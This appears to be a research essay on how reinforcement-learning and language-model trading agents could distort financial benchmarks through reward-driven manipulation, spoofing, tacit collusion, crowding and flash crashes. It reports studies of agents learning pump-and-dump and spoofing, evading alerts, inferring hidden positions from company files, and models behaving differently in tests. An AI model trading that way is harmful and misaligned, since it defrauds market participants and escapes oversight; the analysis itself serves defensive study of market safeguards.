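| Manipulator | Loses | Gains more than it loses | Gains |
| Background traders | Gain | No stake | Gain |
| Holders of the opposite linked position | Not in the market | Lose | Lose |

The background traders gain because the manipulator gives them better prices than they would otherwise get. Shearer and colleagues point out that these traders have no reason to avoid the manipulator or help anyone stop it. The people who lose money from the manipulation are outside the market and may never look at its trades.

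Trading also becomes less useful to the market as a whole. A trader who values a unit at 101,000 might sell it for 102,000 to a manipulator that values it at 100,000. The seller gains 1,000 and the manipulator loses 2,000, and the unit goes to the one who values it less. In the simulation, such trades reduced the total gains from trading, although the background traders' share of those gains rose.

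The researchers trained the learning manipulator with deep deterministic policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning suited to actions that can take any value in a range, such as a price. It trains two neural networks together. The actor takes in market information and outputs an action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. During training, the software adds random noise to the actor's output so that the agent also tries actions it would not have chosen. The software stores the results, uses them to improve the critic's predictions, and adjusts the actor towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward.

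Shearer and Rauterberg report the same winners and losers as in the earlier version. The manipulator earned less from trading and significantly more from the benchmark, and the total gains from trading fell.

### Why losing trades earned a reward

The manipulator's payoff has two parts:

total payoff = profit from trading + (linked units × benchmark)

An agent trained on this formula can learn to manipulate the benchmark even if nobody mentions manipulation. At first its orders are close to random. In some sessions it happens to buy at high prices, the benchmark ends slightly higher, and the total payoff rises even though the trades lost money. Training then makes similar orders more likely. After enough sessions the agent regularly overpays, and training leaves only a set of numbers that turn market conditions into orders.

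The oil example shows how much depends on the second part of the formula. Suppose the agent's reward counts only a fraction w of the linked position. The reward for buying Q barrels in the window becomes

reward = (L/2) × Q × (wN − Q),

which is greatest at Q = wN/2. If the reward counts the whole position, w is 1 and the best purchase is 50,000 barrels, as before. If w is 0.1, it is 5,000 barrels, which raises the benchmark by two and a half cents and earns the firm $2,375. If w is zero, every purchase loses money and the agent learns to buy nothing.

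The researchers arguably did tell their agent to move the benchmark, since they rewarded it for the result and named it the manipulator. The experiment therefore can't show how often manipulation would emerge in an agent built for another purpose. But a firm could write the same reward without thinking about the benchmark. An oil company that trades barrels and also holds oil contracts would normally judge an agent by the company's overall earnings, which include gains and losses on those contracts.

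A more serious weakness is that none of the five settings available to the background traders let them recognise an artificial price and trade against it. In a real market some traders would do that, while others might think the rise reflected news and buy too, pushing the price up further. The simulation can't show which reaction would have the larger effect. It also has no supervisor, no fines and no rival whose linked position would gain from the opposite price move.

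Opponents that learn would also change the problem. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, trained reinforcement-learning investors in a market with realistic price impact. The investors behaved broadly like an ideal trader with full knowledge of the market, but fell short of it when many of them traded together and disturbed one another's learning. A manipulator might learn less in such a market than it does against ten simple traders, but prices could still be distorted. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports simulations in which learning algorithms manipulated prices for profit and also found ways to collude.

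### Profit from price impact alone

In the oil example, taking the linked position out of the reward stops the agent from pushing the price, because the price falls back and each push costs money. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026), Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo studied a market that has no benchmark but in which a push can pay for itself. Their agent starts with no holdings, trades for 21 steps and has to finish with none.

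If v is the amount the agent buys at step t (negative when it sells), the market price S moves according to

S(t) = S(t−1) + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + σ × random shock.

The agent trades at S(t−1) + κ × v, where the κ term is a temporary cost that affects only that trade. The second term in the first equation is permanent price impact, which lasts until other trades or shocks change the price. The volatility, σ, sets the size of the random shocks. The round-trip condition requires the 21 values of v to add up to zero, so the agent can't profit just by holding the asset while it rises for other reasons.

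Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001, κ to 0.0003 and δ to 0.1, and capped each trade at 15 units. The low δ makes manipulation possible because a large trade moves the price hardly more than a small one. Buying one unit at each of ten steps raises the price by 0.0010 in total, while selling all ten units in one step lowers it by only 0.00013. A trader can therefore buy slowly to push the price up, then sell quickly near the top. If δ were 1, the sale would undo the whole rise and the trader would lose the temporary costs.

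Trades also have to be small, because the temporary cost of a ten-unit sale is 0.0030 a unit, three times the rise. Under the researchers' formula for traders who use one buying speed and one selling speed, the best plan is to buy about 0.18 units at each of 18 steps and sell 1.1 units at each of the last three. This plan earns 0.0010 on average.

They tested whether a learner could find such a plan from limited data. Their agent used deep deterministic policy gradient, observed only its holdings, the time and the price, and trained for 500 sessions. They compared it with a more conventional method that starts with the correct equations but has to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before calculating the best plan. They also calculated plans from the true values, which no real trader would know. The table shows the average profit over 1,000 test sessions, in ten-thousandths.

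| Method | Low volatility (σ = 0.002) | Middle (σ = 0.003) | High (σ = 0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, any speeds | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| True values, two speeds | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learner, 500 sessions | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At low volatility the price data were clean enough for 5,000 orders to give good estimates, and the conventional method beat the learner. At middle volatility the estimates were worse and the learner did better. At high volatility no method made a reliable profit. The learner's highest average, 11, could easily be luck (p = 0.40) because the random price moves were so large. The large losses in the third and fourth rows come from plans that traded heavily on wrong estimates.

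The learner's win at middle volatility is modest because the method it beat had found almost nothing. When the researchers repeated that method's estimation 100 times, using 5,000 orders each time, the resulting plan had a statistically significant result in only 5% of the repeats, about what chance alone would produce. On average, the learner earned a fifth as much as the best plan, though its profit varied much less from session to session.

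It is also unclear how much the agent discovered. Tsaknaki and colleagues define the reward at each step as the price times the amount bought, minus the temporary cost. This treats a purchase as income, so the agent favours buying, and the round-trip condition then forces it to sell at the last step. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought everything back at the end. They acknowledge that the direction comes from the reward, so the set-up at least partly determined the general shape of the strategy. The agent itself seems to have learned the size of its trades. By the researchers' formula, the best possible plan with 20 equal purchases and one sale earns 5 ten-thousandths, the same amount the agent earned.

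The researchers tested three levels of volatility. Only the highest came from real data, on Microsoft's shares, and every method failed at that level. The other two were less than a fifth as high. Real volatility would therefore have protected this market, at least from a trader with 500 or 5,000 observations, but a large firm could collect far more.

The experiment still matters for benchmarks, because it suggests that an agent could move one without a motive to do so. If the calculation window covered the steps in which the agent was buying, the benchmark would rise with the price. The firm might hold no contract that gained from the rise, in which case an investigator looking for a linked position would find none.

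### Earlier experiments: spoofing, pumping and dumping

Researchers had found simpler forms of learned manipulation years earlier. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe work from 2016 in which Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang gave a learning agent a set of actions that already included manipulative ones such as spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply and demand. The agent only had to learn when those actions were profitable.

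Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, gave the software no strategies. He used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selection and random change. Each candidate was a script of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one or do nothing. The algorithm started with 10,000 random scripts and ran each in a simulated market with 900 other traders. It kept the 400 most profitable, mixed and altered the others, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulated sessions.

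The winning script carried out a pump-and-dump. It bought heavily at the start, the price rose, trend-following traders kept it rising, and the script then sold to them at the higher price. Mizuta also ran the algorithm with prices that the script's trades could not affect, as in a backtest, where a firm tests a strategy on historical data. In that run, the winning script simply bought while the price was below fair value.

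The other traders in Mizuta's market were unusually easy to lead because their formula allowed a weight on recent trends up to 100 times the largest weight on fair value. They also started from the same random numbers in every session, so the algorithm could fit its script to one exact sequence of events. Mizuta ran the procedure only once, and argued that one run was enough to show such a discovery was possible.

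For a firm that wants to avoid manipulation, the more useful result is the one from backtests: an agent trained only on recorded prices can't learn to move a benchmark, because its trades don't change those prices. But it also can't learn how its own trades affect the prices it gets. A firm that wants an agent to buy large amounts cheaply has to include price impact in the training, and an agent that keeps learning in a live market will encounter price impact there.

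In later work, an agent learned to spoof without being given spoofing as an option. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Byrd in which a reinforcement-learning trader, rewarded for profit, found that spoofing was its best strategy. The other traders in the simulation reacted to the order book, so false orders could mislead them. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), in its summary of such studies, notes that the agent also had to be able to place and cancel limit orders, which wait on the book at a stated price. Almost any market-making program can place and cancel these orders.

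In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (November 2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out when a market-making algorithm would learn to spoof. Their algorithm earns money by buying slightly below the market price and selling slightly above it, and its reward includes a penalty for holding too much of the asset. To help fill a small buy order, it can also place a large sell order. Other traders see more selling than buying on the book, expect the price to fall and hurry to sell, which makes the buy order more likely to be filled.

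Other traders react strongly in real data. For Apple shares in April 2023, orders to sell immediately arrived about ten times as often when the best offers to sell were at least twice the size of the best offers to buy as in the reverse case. This is a correlation, and a false order may have less effect than a genuine one. Cartea and colleagues found that their conclusions hold even if a false order only sometimes tilts the book, provided it meaningfully changes the odds.

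The penalty for holdings matters because somebody may accept the large order before the algorithm cancels it, which leaves the algorithm with an unintended position. If the designer sets a low penalty, that position matters little and the best strategy involves more frequent spoofing. As the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) narrows, the algorithm gains less from waiting for others to accept its orders, and spoofing is worthwhile under fewer settings. At a spread of zero, it is never worthwhile. For each of the Nasdaq stocks examined, the best strategy included spoofing over some range of penalties.

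The paper's result describes the best strategy, so it applies to any learning method that finds that strategy, but it can't show how quickly a particular program would find it. The paper also defines spoofing more broadly than usual, as any large order followed by an order on the opposite side. In some of these cases, a filled large order is an acceptable outcome for the algorithm, and a court that asks whether the trader meant to cancel the order might not call them spoofing.

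An agent can move a benchmark without holding a position linked to it. Spoofing during the calculation window can shift the trades that enter the benchmark. If the benchmark is built from quotes, as the VIX is, the false order itself may enter the calculation.

### Tests on language models

A language-model agent can have information about spoofing, including that it is illegal, before it places its first order. It doesn't need thousands of sessions to discover the method, and it may decline to use it.

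In November 2026, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (*TradeGauntlet*) put two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in charge of a simulated trading account for 1,680 sessions. In half of the design the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply, and in the other half it had to make a market. Once a minute for 12 minutes, it received the order book, its own orders and its trades, and replied with new orders. In many of the sessions, other traders moved their prices when buy and sell orders on the book became unbalanced, so misleading orders could have influenced those prices.

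Software checked the orders for suspicious patterns, such as a large order that the model cancelled soon after trading on the other side. It found no spoofing in any session. The only alerts were self-matches, in which the model's new order traded with its own earlier one. These occurred only in market making when no filter blocked them.

| Model and instructions, market making without a filter | Sessions with a self-match |
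|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, task only | 10 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with a one-sentence conduct reminder | 2 of 30 |
| Haiku 5.5, both versions | 3 of 240 |

Self-matches can distort a benchmark even though they look like carelessness. Each one records a trade at a price that no independent buyer and seller agreed on. These trades count in a VWAP like any other trade unless the exchange prevents them or the administrator excludes them.

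Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet directly to design order patterns that would profit from the price response without triggering the alerts. It refused in all 240 rounds, calling the task a request for spoofing and offering to help with detection instead. They tested only one wording of the prompt.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't answer the question about benchmarks. The models had ordinary tasks and no linked position, so they stood to gain little from moving a price. They also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off and carried nothing over between sessions. An agent that a firm trains further on its trading profit would be in a situation closer to that of the reinforcement-learning traders.

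Other experiments with language models measured prices without testing for manipulation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price tracked fair value more closely when language models made up a larger share of the traders. The models could tell how far the price was from fair value and made money by correcting it. A linked position would give them a reason to move the price away from fair value.

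*Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets. Mixed groups of models produced large price swings without any outside shock or plan to distort prices, and agents that succeeded in raising their own profit sometimes made the swings worse. The clearest case of learned manipulation involving a language model is described in the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). A reinforcement-learning trader raised its profit by about 50% by controlling what a language model posted on a simulated social feed.

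The rates from these experiments therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a language-model agent is to move a benchmark when its employer would gain. Measuring that would take a fairly simple change to a simulator like the one Nandi and colleagues built. Researchers would add a contract that settles against the average price, tell some agents about it, and compare their orders near settlement with those of agents that had no contract.

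### Hiding the linked position from the agent

If a position linked to a benchmark gives an agent a reason to move the benchmark, the firm's obvious remedy is to remove the position from the agent's reward, from the information it receives, or from both.

Removing it from the reward sets w to zero in the oil formula, and the remedy works completely in that case. A firm could do this by judging the agent only on the prices it gets for its own trades. The change has no effect on an agent that profits from price impact alone, as in the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, or on one that spoofs to get better prices for ordinary trades.

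Hiding the position from the agent is a much weaker safeguard if the agent is still rewarded for the firm's total profit. The agent will learn to make whatever purchase earns the most on average. In the oil formula, N becomes the firm's average linked position, and the best purchase is half of that. If the firm gains from a higher benchmark on half of all days and gains equally from a lower one on the other half, its average position is zero and the agent learns not to move the price.

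Few firms are so evenly balanced. Suppose the firm gains from a higher benchmark on seven days out of ten and from a lower one on the other three, always with 100,000 barrels at stake. Its average linked position is then 40,000 barrels. The agent is never shown the contracts, but it learns to buy 20,000 barrels every day, which distorts the benchmark. The firm makes $8,000 on each of the seven days and loses $12,000 on each of the other three, for an average gain of $2,000 a day.

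The agent could do better if it knew which kind of day it was. Linked positions leave traces in data that an agent may need for its work, such as margin payments (cash that a trader deposits against possible losses) or the firm's other orders. If one of these always revealed the direction, the agent would be back to the full $12,500 a day. A learner doesn't need to understand the clue, only to notice that buying pays better when it is present. A language-model agent might infer the direction from general knowledge. For example, an agent that trades for an airline could guess that the airline has protected itself against expensive fuel and will receive money if the oil benchmark rises. If the agent can search the company's files, it might find the contract.

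The parent firm can also reintroduce the linked position's influence without telling the agent anything. Suppose a firm tries 20 versions of a trading agent, rewards each one only for its own trades, and then keeps the version that was running when the firm as a whole earned the most. Some versions will happen to buy more heavily in the calculation window than others. If the firm usually gains from a higher benchmark, it is more likely to keep those versions. Over many rounds, this would resemble Mizuta's genetic algorithm, with the firm's total profit as the selection criterion. Similarly, in a layered trading system, a top-level program that adjusts the timing of orders and is rewarded for total profit could learn to schedule purchases inside the window, while the program that places them follows its rules and has no information about any contract.

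Hiding positions also creates a problem for agents that need them. An agent that hedges options, for example, uses the firm's option positions to calculate how many shares to buy. The firm could leave the position visible to this agent but value it in the reward at a price from before the calculation window opened. The agent's trades inside the window could not change that value, so it would have nothing to gain there from moving the benchmark. The firm would need to reward good hedging separately. It would also need to choose the earlier price carefully, because an agent that is already trading when the firm records that price can learn to push it instead.

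## How several agents can distort a price together

A firm can stop rewarding its own agent for moving a benchmark, but it can't control other firms' agents, which also affect the price. Agents can jointly distort a price in two ways. In tacit collusion, they learn to coordinate without any agreement or communication, because coordinating raises their joint profit. In crowding, they place similar orders at the same time only because they rely on the same models or data.

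### What traders gain by holding back

Suppose two speculators each learn that a share priced at $100 is worth $106. Every share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| First speculator buys | Second buys | Final price | First one's profit | Second one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | $104.00 | $400 | $400 |
| 150 | 150 | $103.00 | $450 | $450 |
| 225 | 150 | $103.75 | $506.25 | $337.50 |

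If the two speculators formed a cartel, each would buy 150. But when one buys 150, the other earns more by buying 225, so competing speculators end up buying 200 each, where neither can gain by changing only its own order. Competition reduces the speculators' profits but helps everyone who relies on the price, because the price moves two-thirds of the way to $106 instead of half.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs would learn the cartel's restraint. They used a repeated version of Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of informed trading. Speculators receive information about an asset's value and place orders. Noise traders buy and sell at random, some long-term investors trade without regard to the information, and a market maker sets the price.

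The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each round it updates the entry for the action it took:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + ρ × best value available next round)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries another, which it does less often as training goes on. The programs don't communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

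Goldstein reports that the programs still earned more than competing traders would when there was little noise trading or a lot of it, but not when there was a moderate amount. The programs held back for different reasons in the two cases.

### Punishment in quiet markets, bad luck in noisy ones

In a quiet market, the programs learned to punish one another. In the example, the speculator that buys 225 shares gains an extra $56.25 that day, but the price ends at $103.75 instead of $103. The other speculator might respond to any price above a threshold, for example $103.50, by going back to 200 shares for two rounds. The first speculator's best reply is then also 200 shares, which earns it $400 instead of $450 in each of those rounds, so it loses $100 in total, more than the $56.25 it gained. A Q-learning program can learn this without a theory of its rival, because poor rounds follow large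 purchases and lower the values of those purchases in its table.

This only works if the other speculator can detect the extra buying from the price. When random orders regularly move the price by a dollar or two, the speculator can't tell whether a 75-cent move came from extra buying or from those orders.

In noisy markets, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose random orders push the price up by $3 in half the rounds and down by $3 in the rest. With the other speculator at 150 shares, buying 225 earns $1,181.25 in a good round and loses $168.75 in a bad one, while buying 150 earns $900 or nothing. The larger purchase earns more on average, but a program that happens to try it mostly in bad rounds rates it poorly and stops using it. That error lasts because the program rarely tries the trade again, whereas it repeats trades that good luck has made look too profitable,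 and the later results correct its estimate. Goldstein calls the outcome in quiet markets "artificial intelligence" and the one in noisy markets "artificial stupidity".

In both cases the market became less liquid and its prices carried less information. In the example, a benchmark taken from the final price would be $3 below the share's true value instead of $2. After bad news it would be too high by the same amount. This can happen even if no agent holds a linked position, and an investigator looking for unusually heavy trading would find lighter trading than normal.

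### Agents that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports the opposite pricing error, in which the price moves too far. Its market includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means. The informed speculators use a more advanced method, which Goldstein calls "coupled Q-learning", to anticipate how today's trades will affect later conditions.

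When the asset's value rose, these speculators bought heavily together and pushed the price above the new value. The trend-followers bought too. The speculators then sold together, and the price fell back to the asset's true value. They could also do the reverse and drive the price too low. Programs using the simpler form of Q-learning did not do this.

Mizuta's pump-and-dump script exploited trend-followers similarly, but it acted alone. Several speculators acting together have a harder problem, because each wants to sell just before the others. Goldstein says the mechanism that keeps them cooperating resembles the punishments in quiet markets but is more complex. A benchmark calculated near the peak of such a price path would be too high, though one calculated an hour later might be accurate.

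### How far the collusion results carry

Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke a law, but it matters less to someone whose contract settles against the price, because the price is equally wrong whatever the behaviour is called.

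A more damaging objection is that the markets are artificial. Goldstein argues that this is less of a problem than in experiments on people, because the programs cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true of a Q-learning table, but a program's strategy depends on the market it learned in, and these markets have a single asset and a few informed traders. Goldstein's claim is also less true of language models. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

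Experiments on how sellers set prices suggest two further limits: agents can be slow to learn, and they coordinate less well in larger groups. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that Q-learning sellers took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their prices, or more than 3,000 years at one round per trading day. Two sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make, but four captured only about 56%.

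Firms can get round the training time by using a simulator, but the agent then learns alongside simulated rivals, and a punishment only deters rivals that have learned to expect it. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that pricing programs that colluded with their training partners generally failed to collude with new ones.

The choice of algorithm also affects prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that programs ended up much closer to competitive prices when they could work out what they would have earned from prices they had not charged. A trading program could often use market data in a similar way to estimate what a larger order would have earned. This should correct the bad-luck error in noisy markets, but it would not remove the punishments in quiet ones.

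Goldstein also points out that researchers lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can yet check for this kind of collusion in real markets. The simulations show that collusion is possible among a small, stable group of learning agents that interact repeatedly, but they are weak evidence about a large market where firms replace their agents every few months.

### Crowding without a strategy

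Crowding requires less, since agents can do it without having interacted before. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated an "agentic wealth layer", in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The simulation runs in daily steps and uses actual share returns from 1990 to 2022. In the main case, the agents hold 5% of the market.

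The agents follow rules instead of running on real language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of such models. He assumed that 40% of the variation in an agent's view comes from the client's own circumstances. Of the rest, 48% is common to all AI models and 52% is specific to one provider. In September 2026 a single provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, and the chance that two random users had the same provider was 0.66. The correlation between two clients' views is therefore

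0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49.

The average across a very large group of investors with a correlation of 0.49 varies as much as the average across about two independent investors (1/0.49). If no two clients shared a provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would still be only 3.5, because different providers' models tend to give similar answers. Kohli's provider shares come from general chatbot use, but wealth platforms buy from a less concentrated market. Using provider shares based on business spending raises the number from about two to 2.7.

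#### Why similar views did not sink the index

Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole index down over five days. In the worst 1% of periods, this fall exceeded 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. These thresholds did not rise when more clients used the same provider.

An agent that decides to buy one share usually sells others to pay for it. If a million agents do this together, the favoured share rises and the others fall, but the index barely moves. The index falls when agents reduce their holdings of every share at the same time, and in the model their risk rules make them do so. Half the agents cut their holdings when market volatility exceeds a target, and three in ten halve theirs after a loss of 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves. With identical views, agents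 that checked risk daily and traded immediately produced severe falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those produced by an automated adviser that reviewed each client once a month. That comparison rests on only three simulation runs at each level, and the margin of error in the main case was wide (1.82 ± 0.79).

Kohli concludes that similar views drive crowding in individual shares. When agents acted on their views more forcefully, price dislocations between shares grew from 3.27% to 4.45%, while the severe index fall hardly changed. His evidence that the concentration of providers causes the crowding is much weaker. Dividing the clients equally among ten providers reduced the dislocations by only 1% in the main case and 5% with the more forceful agents, both within or at the margin of error. Making advice more personal reduced them by 10% and 15%. Agreement between different companies' models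 seems to matter more than any one company's market share.

These results suggest that a benchmark's exposure depends on what it measures. The closing price of one share can be distorted when many agents hold the same view of that share. A broad index is better protected against this, but not against risk rules that make agents sell every share on the same day.

#### False information

An error at one provider lowered the index much more when that provider was dominant. Kohli made agents too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might, and compared the result with the same market without the error. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the error affected only the dominant provider's clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false information, having ten of them gave no protection. The index fell by 1.28% with ten equal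 providers and by 1.22% with one dominant provider.

#### Which remedies worked

Kohli reran the main case with one change at a time.

| Change | Effect on the severe index fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No change |
| More personal advice | +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' daily trading when it surges | −35% |
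| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| Spread orders, trading cap and different settings together | −63% |

The combined remedy also reduced the severe fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. It had no clear cost to clients, though the estimates of that cost were very uncertain. Of the single remedies, varying the settings worked better for agents that sell when volatility rises, and spreading the orders worked better for agents that sell after losses.

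The model leaves out traders who might see the selling coming. They could buy the cheap shares and soften the fall, or sell first and deepen it. The agents' share of the market is also an assumption, so the percentages are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting the size of a real fall.

Learning agents can move together even when they do not share a provider. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) described an experiment in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. Q-learning investors tended to act alike, often making the same mistake of withdrawing early. Language models stayed closer to what economic theory recommends, but their group behaviour was less predictable.

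### The Bank of England's warnings

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden named cyber attacks as her most immediate concern for financial stability, but she also warned about trading agents. If they respond in the same way to the same prompts or triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, especially if their objectives have drifted. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulations, called Project Logos, to find out which design features cause agents to herd. Breeden suggested that the work could also test whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals, and whether markets need a "kill switch" to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

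Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about both mechanisms. In 2024 he said that "deep trading agents" could collude in ways that evade detection or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In a speech on 11 November 2026, *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

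Later that month, the committee judged that the use of such agents in important financial functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It added that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended. In the Bank's survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within set limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. The warnings concern what agents could do as their use grows, not collusion or crowding that the Bank has observed.

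### Many agents in one calculation window

Neither Dou and colleagues nor Kohli modeled a benchmark's calculation window, so what follows is inference, using the earlier oil example.

Suppose two agents each hold positions on 100,000 barrels of oil that gain value when the benchmark rises. If either agent raises the benchmark by buying oil during the pricing window, both gain, but only the buyer bears the cost. Each would therefore profit more if the other did more of the buying.

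| Barrels each agent buys | Rise in benchmark | Net gain of each |
|---|---|---|
| 33,333 each (each does the best it can alone) | $0.33 | $22,222 |
| 50,000 each (best joint result) | $0.50 | $25,000 |
| 25,000 and 50,000 | $0.375 | $28,125 and $18,750 |

This is the same kind of choice that the two share speculators face, except that here tacit collusion means trading more, which increases the distortion by half. Benchmarks also make it easier to learn to collude, because the same large traders may trade in the same window every working day and the administrator publishes the result. The currency traders used chat rooms to learn about one another's orders, but learning agents might get enough information from the published number. Noise would make this difficult, because an agent that cut its purchases to 25,000 barrels would lower the benchmark by 12.5 cents, and the oil price can easily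 move that much in half an hour for other reasons.

If one agent's linked position gained from a higher benchmark and the other's from a lower one, their trades would cancel out. In this model, one agent would buy 100,000 barrels, the other would sell 100,000, and the benchmark would stay at $60. Collusion is therefore a concern mainly when the largest traders in the window all gain from the same price move.

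Crowding needs no linked position. Suppose 100 agents each have to buy or sell 1,000 barrels in the window because their clients want the benchmark price. If any two agents' orders have a correlation of r, the typical imbalance between buying and selling (one standard deviation) is

1,000 × √(100 × (1 + 99r)) barrels.

The table applies Kohli's correlations between views to the agents' orders, which assumes that agents with similar views place similar orders.

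| Correlation between orders | Typical imbalance in barrels | Typical move in benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent agents) | 10,000 | $0.05 |
| 0.32 (ten equal providers) | 57,000 | $0.29 |
| 0.49 (one dominant provider) | 70,000 | $0.35 |
| 1 (identical agents) | 100,000 | $0.50 |

Going from independent agents to one dominant provider makes the typical price move seven times larger, although no agent trades more than before. The oil example assumes that price impact grows in proportion to order size. Under the square-root rule in Kohli's model, the move would be about 2.6 times larger. The increase would also be smaller if other traders expected the rush and took the other side in the window, as many already do in closing auctions. If the agents are all buying because of real news about oil, the benchmark should reflect part of the move.

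Spreading orders over five days does little to help these agents, because a client who wants the benchmark price risks getting a different price on every barrel the agent buys outside the window. Giving agents different risk settings could still help, because fewer of them would need to trade on the same day.

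## What happens to benchmarks in a flash crash

Trading agents can also distort a benchmark when nobody holds a position linked to it or is trying to move it, because many sensible safety rules fail at the same time. In a flash crash, a price moves a long way within seconds or minutes and then mostly reverses. The move comes from a sudden loss of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much, rather than from any news important enough to explain it.

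Suppose market makers are ready to buy 1,000 shares at $40.00, another 1,000 at $39.99, and so on down. Someone sells 10,000 shares by mistake, and the price falls by ten cents. The market makers can't tell whether the seller knows something they don't, so half of them withdraw their bids. The fall also sets off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. If these add up to another 10,000 shares, the price falls by another 20 cents, because only half as many bids remain at each level. By the time a third 10,000 shares arrive, nine-tenths of the original bids may have gone, and the price falls by another dollar. The next seller may find no serious bids and trade at an absurd price. Buyers then notice the bargain, market makers return and the price recovers.

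How much a flash crash affects a benchmark depends on which prices the benchmark uses. A crash that ended an hour before the close does not affect the closing price. An average includes part of the crash, and a contract that refers to the day's lowest price uses the single worst trade. The table shows four episodes that involved different weaknesses.

| Episode | Size and duration | What the benchmark showed | Correction or payment |
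|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 6 May 2010 | Dow Jones index down about 9% at worst; most of the sudden fall reversed in about 20 minutes | A normal close, down 348 points | Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Down 9% in under a minute; severe disruption for less than ten minutes | Different lows from different data providers | Some traders cancelled or repriced trades privately |
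| VIX, 5 August 2024 | Up 180% before US shares opened; much lower within hours | Almost 66, then about 39 at the close | None; the peak stands |
| Crypto, 10 October 2025 | $19 billion of positions closed; some token prices wrong for about 40 minutes | A $1 token at about 65 cents on Binance | Binance paid users more than $328 million |

### US shares: selling that fed on its own volume

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly with Securities and Exchange Commission staff, gives the official findings. At 2:32 p.m., with shares already falling, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its target selling rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

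High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions for only seconds or minutes, bought some of these contracts and sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program's target was a percentage of trading volume, so this trading increased the number of contracts it aimed to sell. With a 9% target, a rise in volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000 increases sales from 900 to 1,800, even if no new investor wants to buy. By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.

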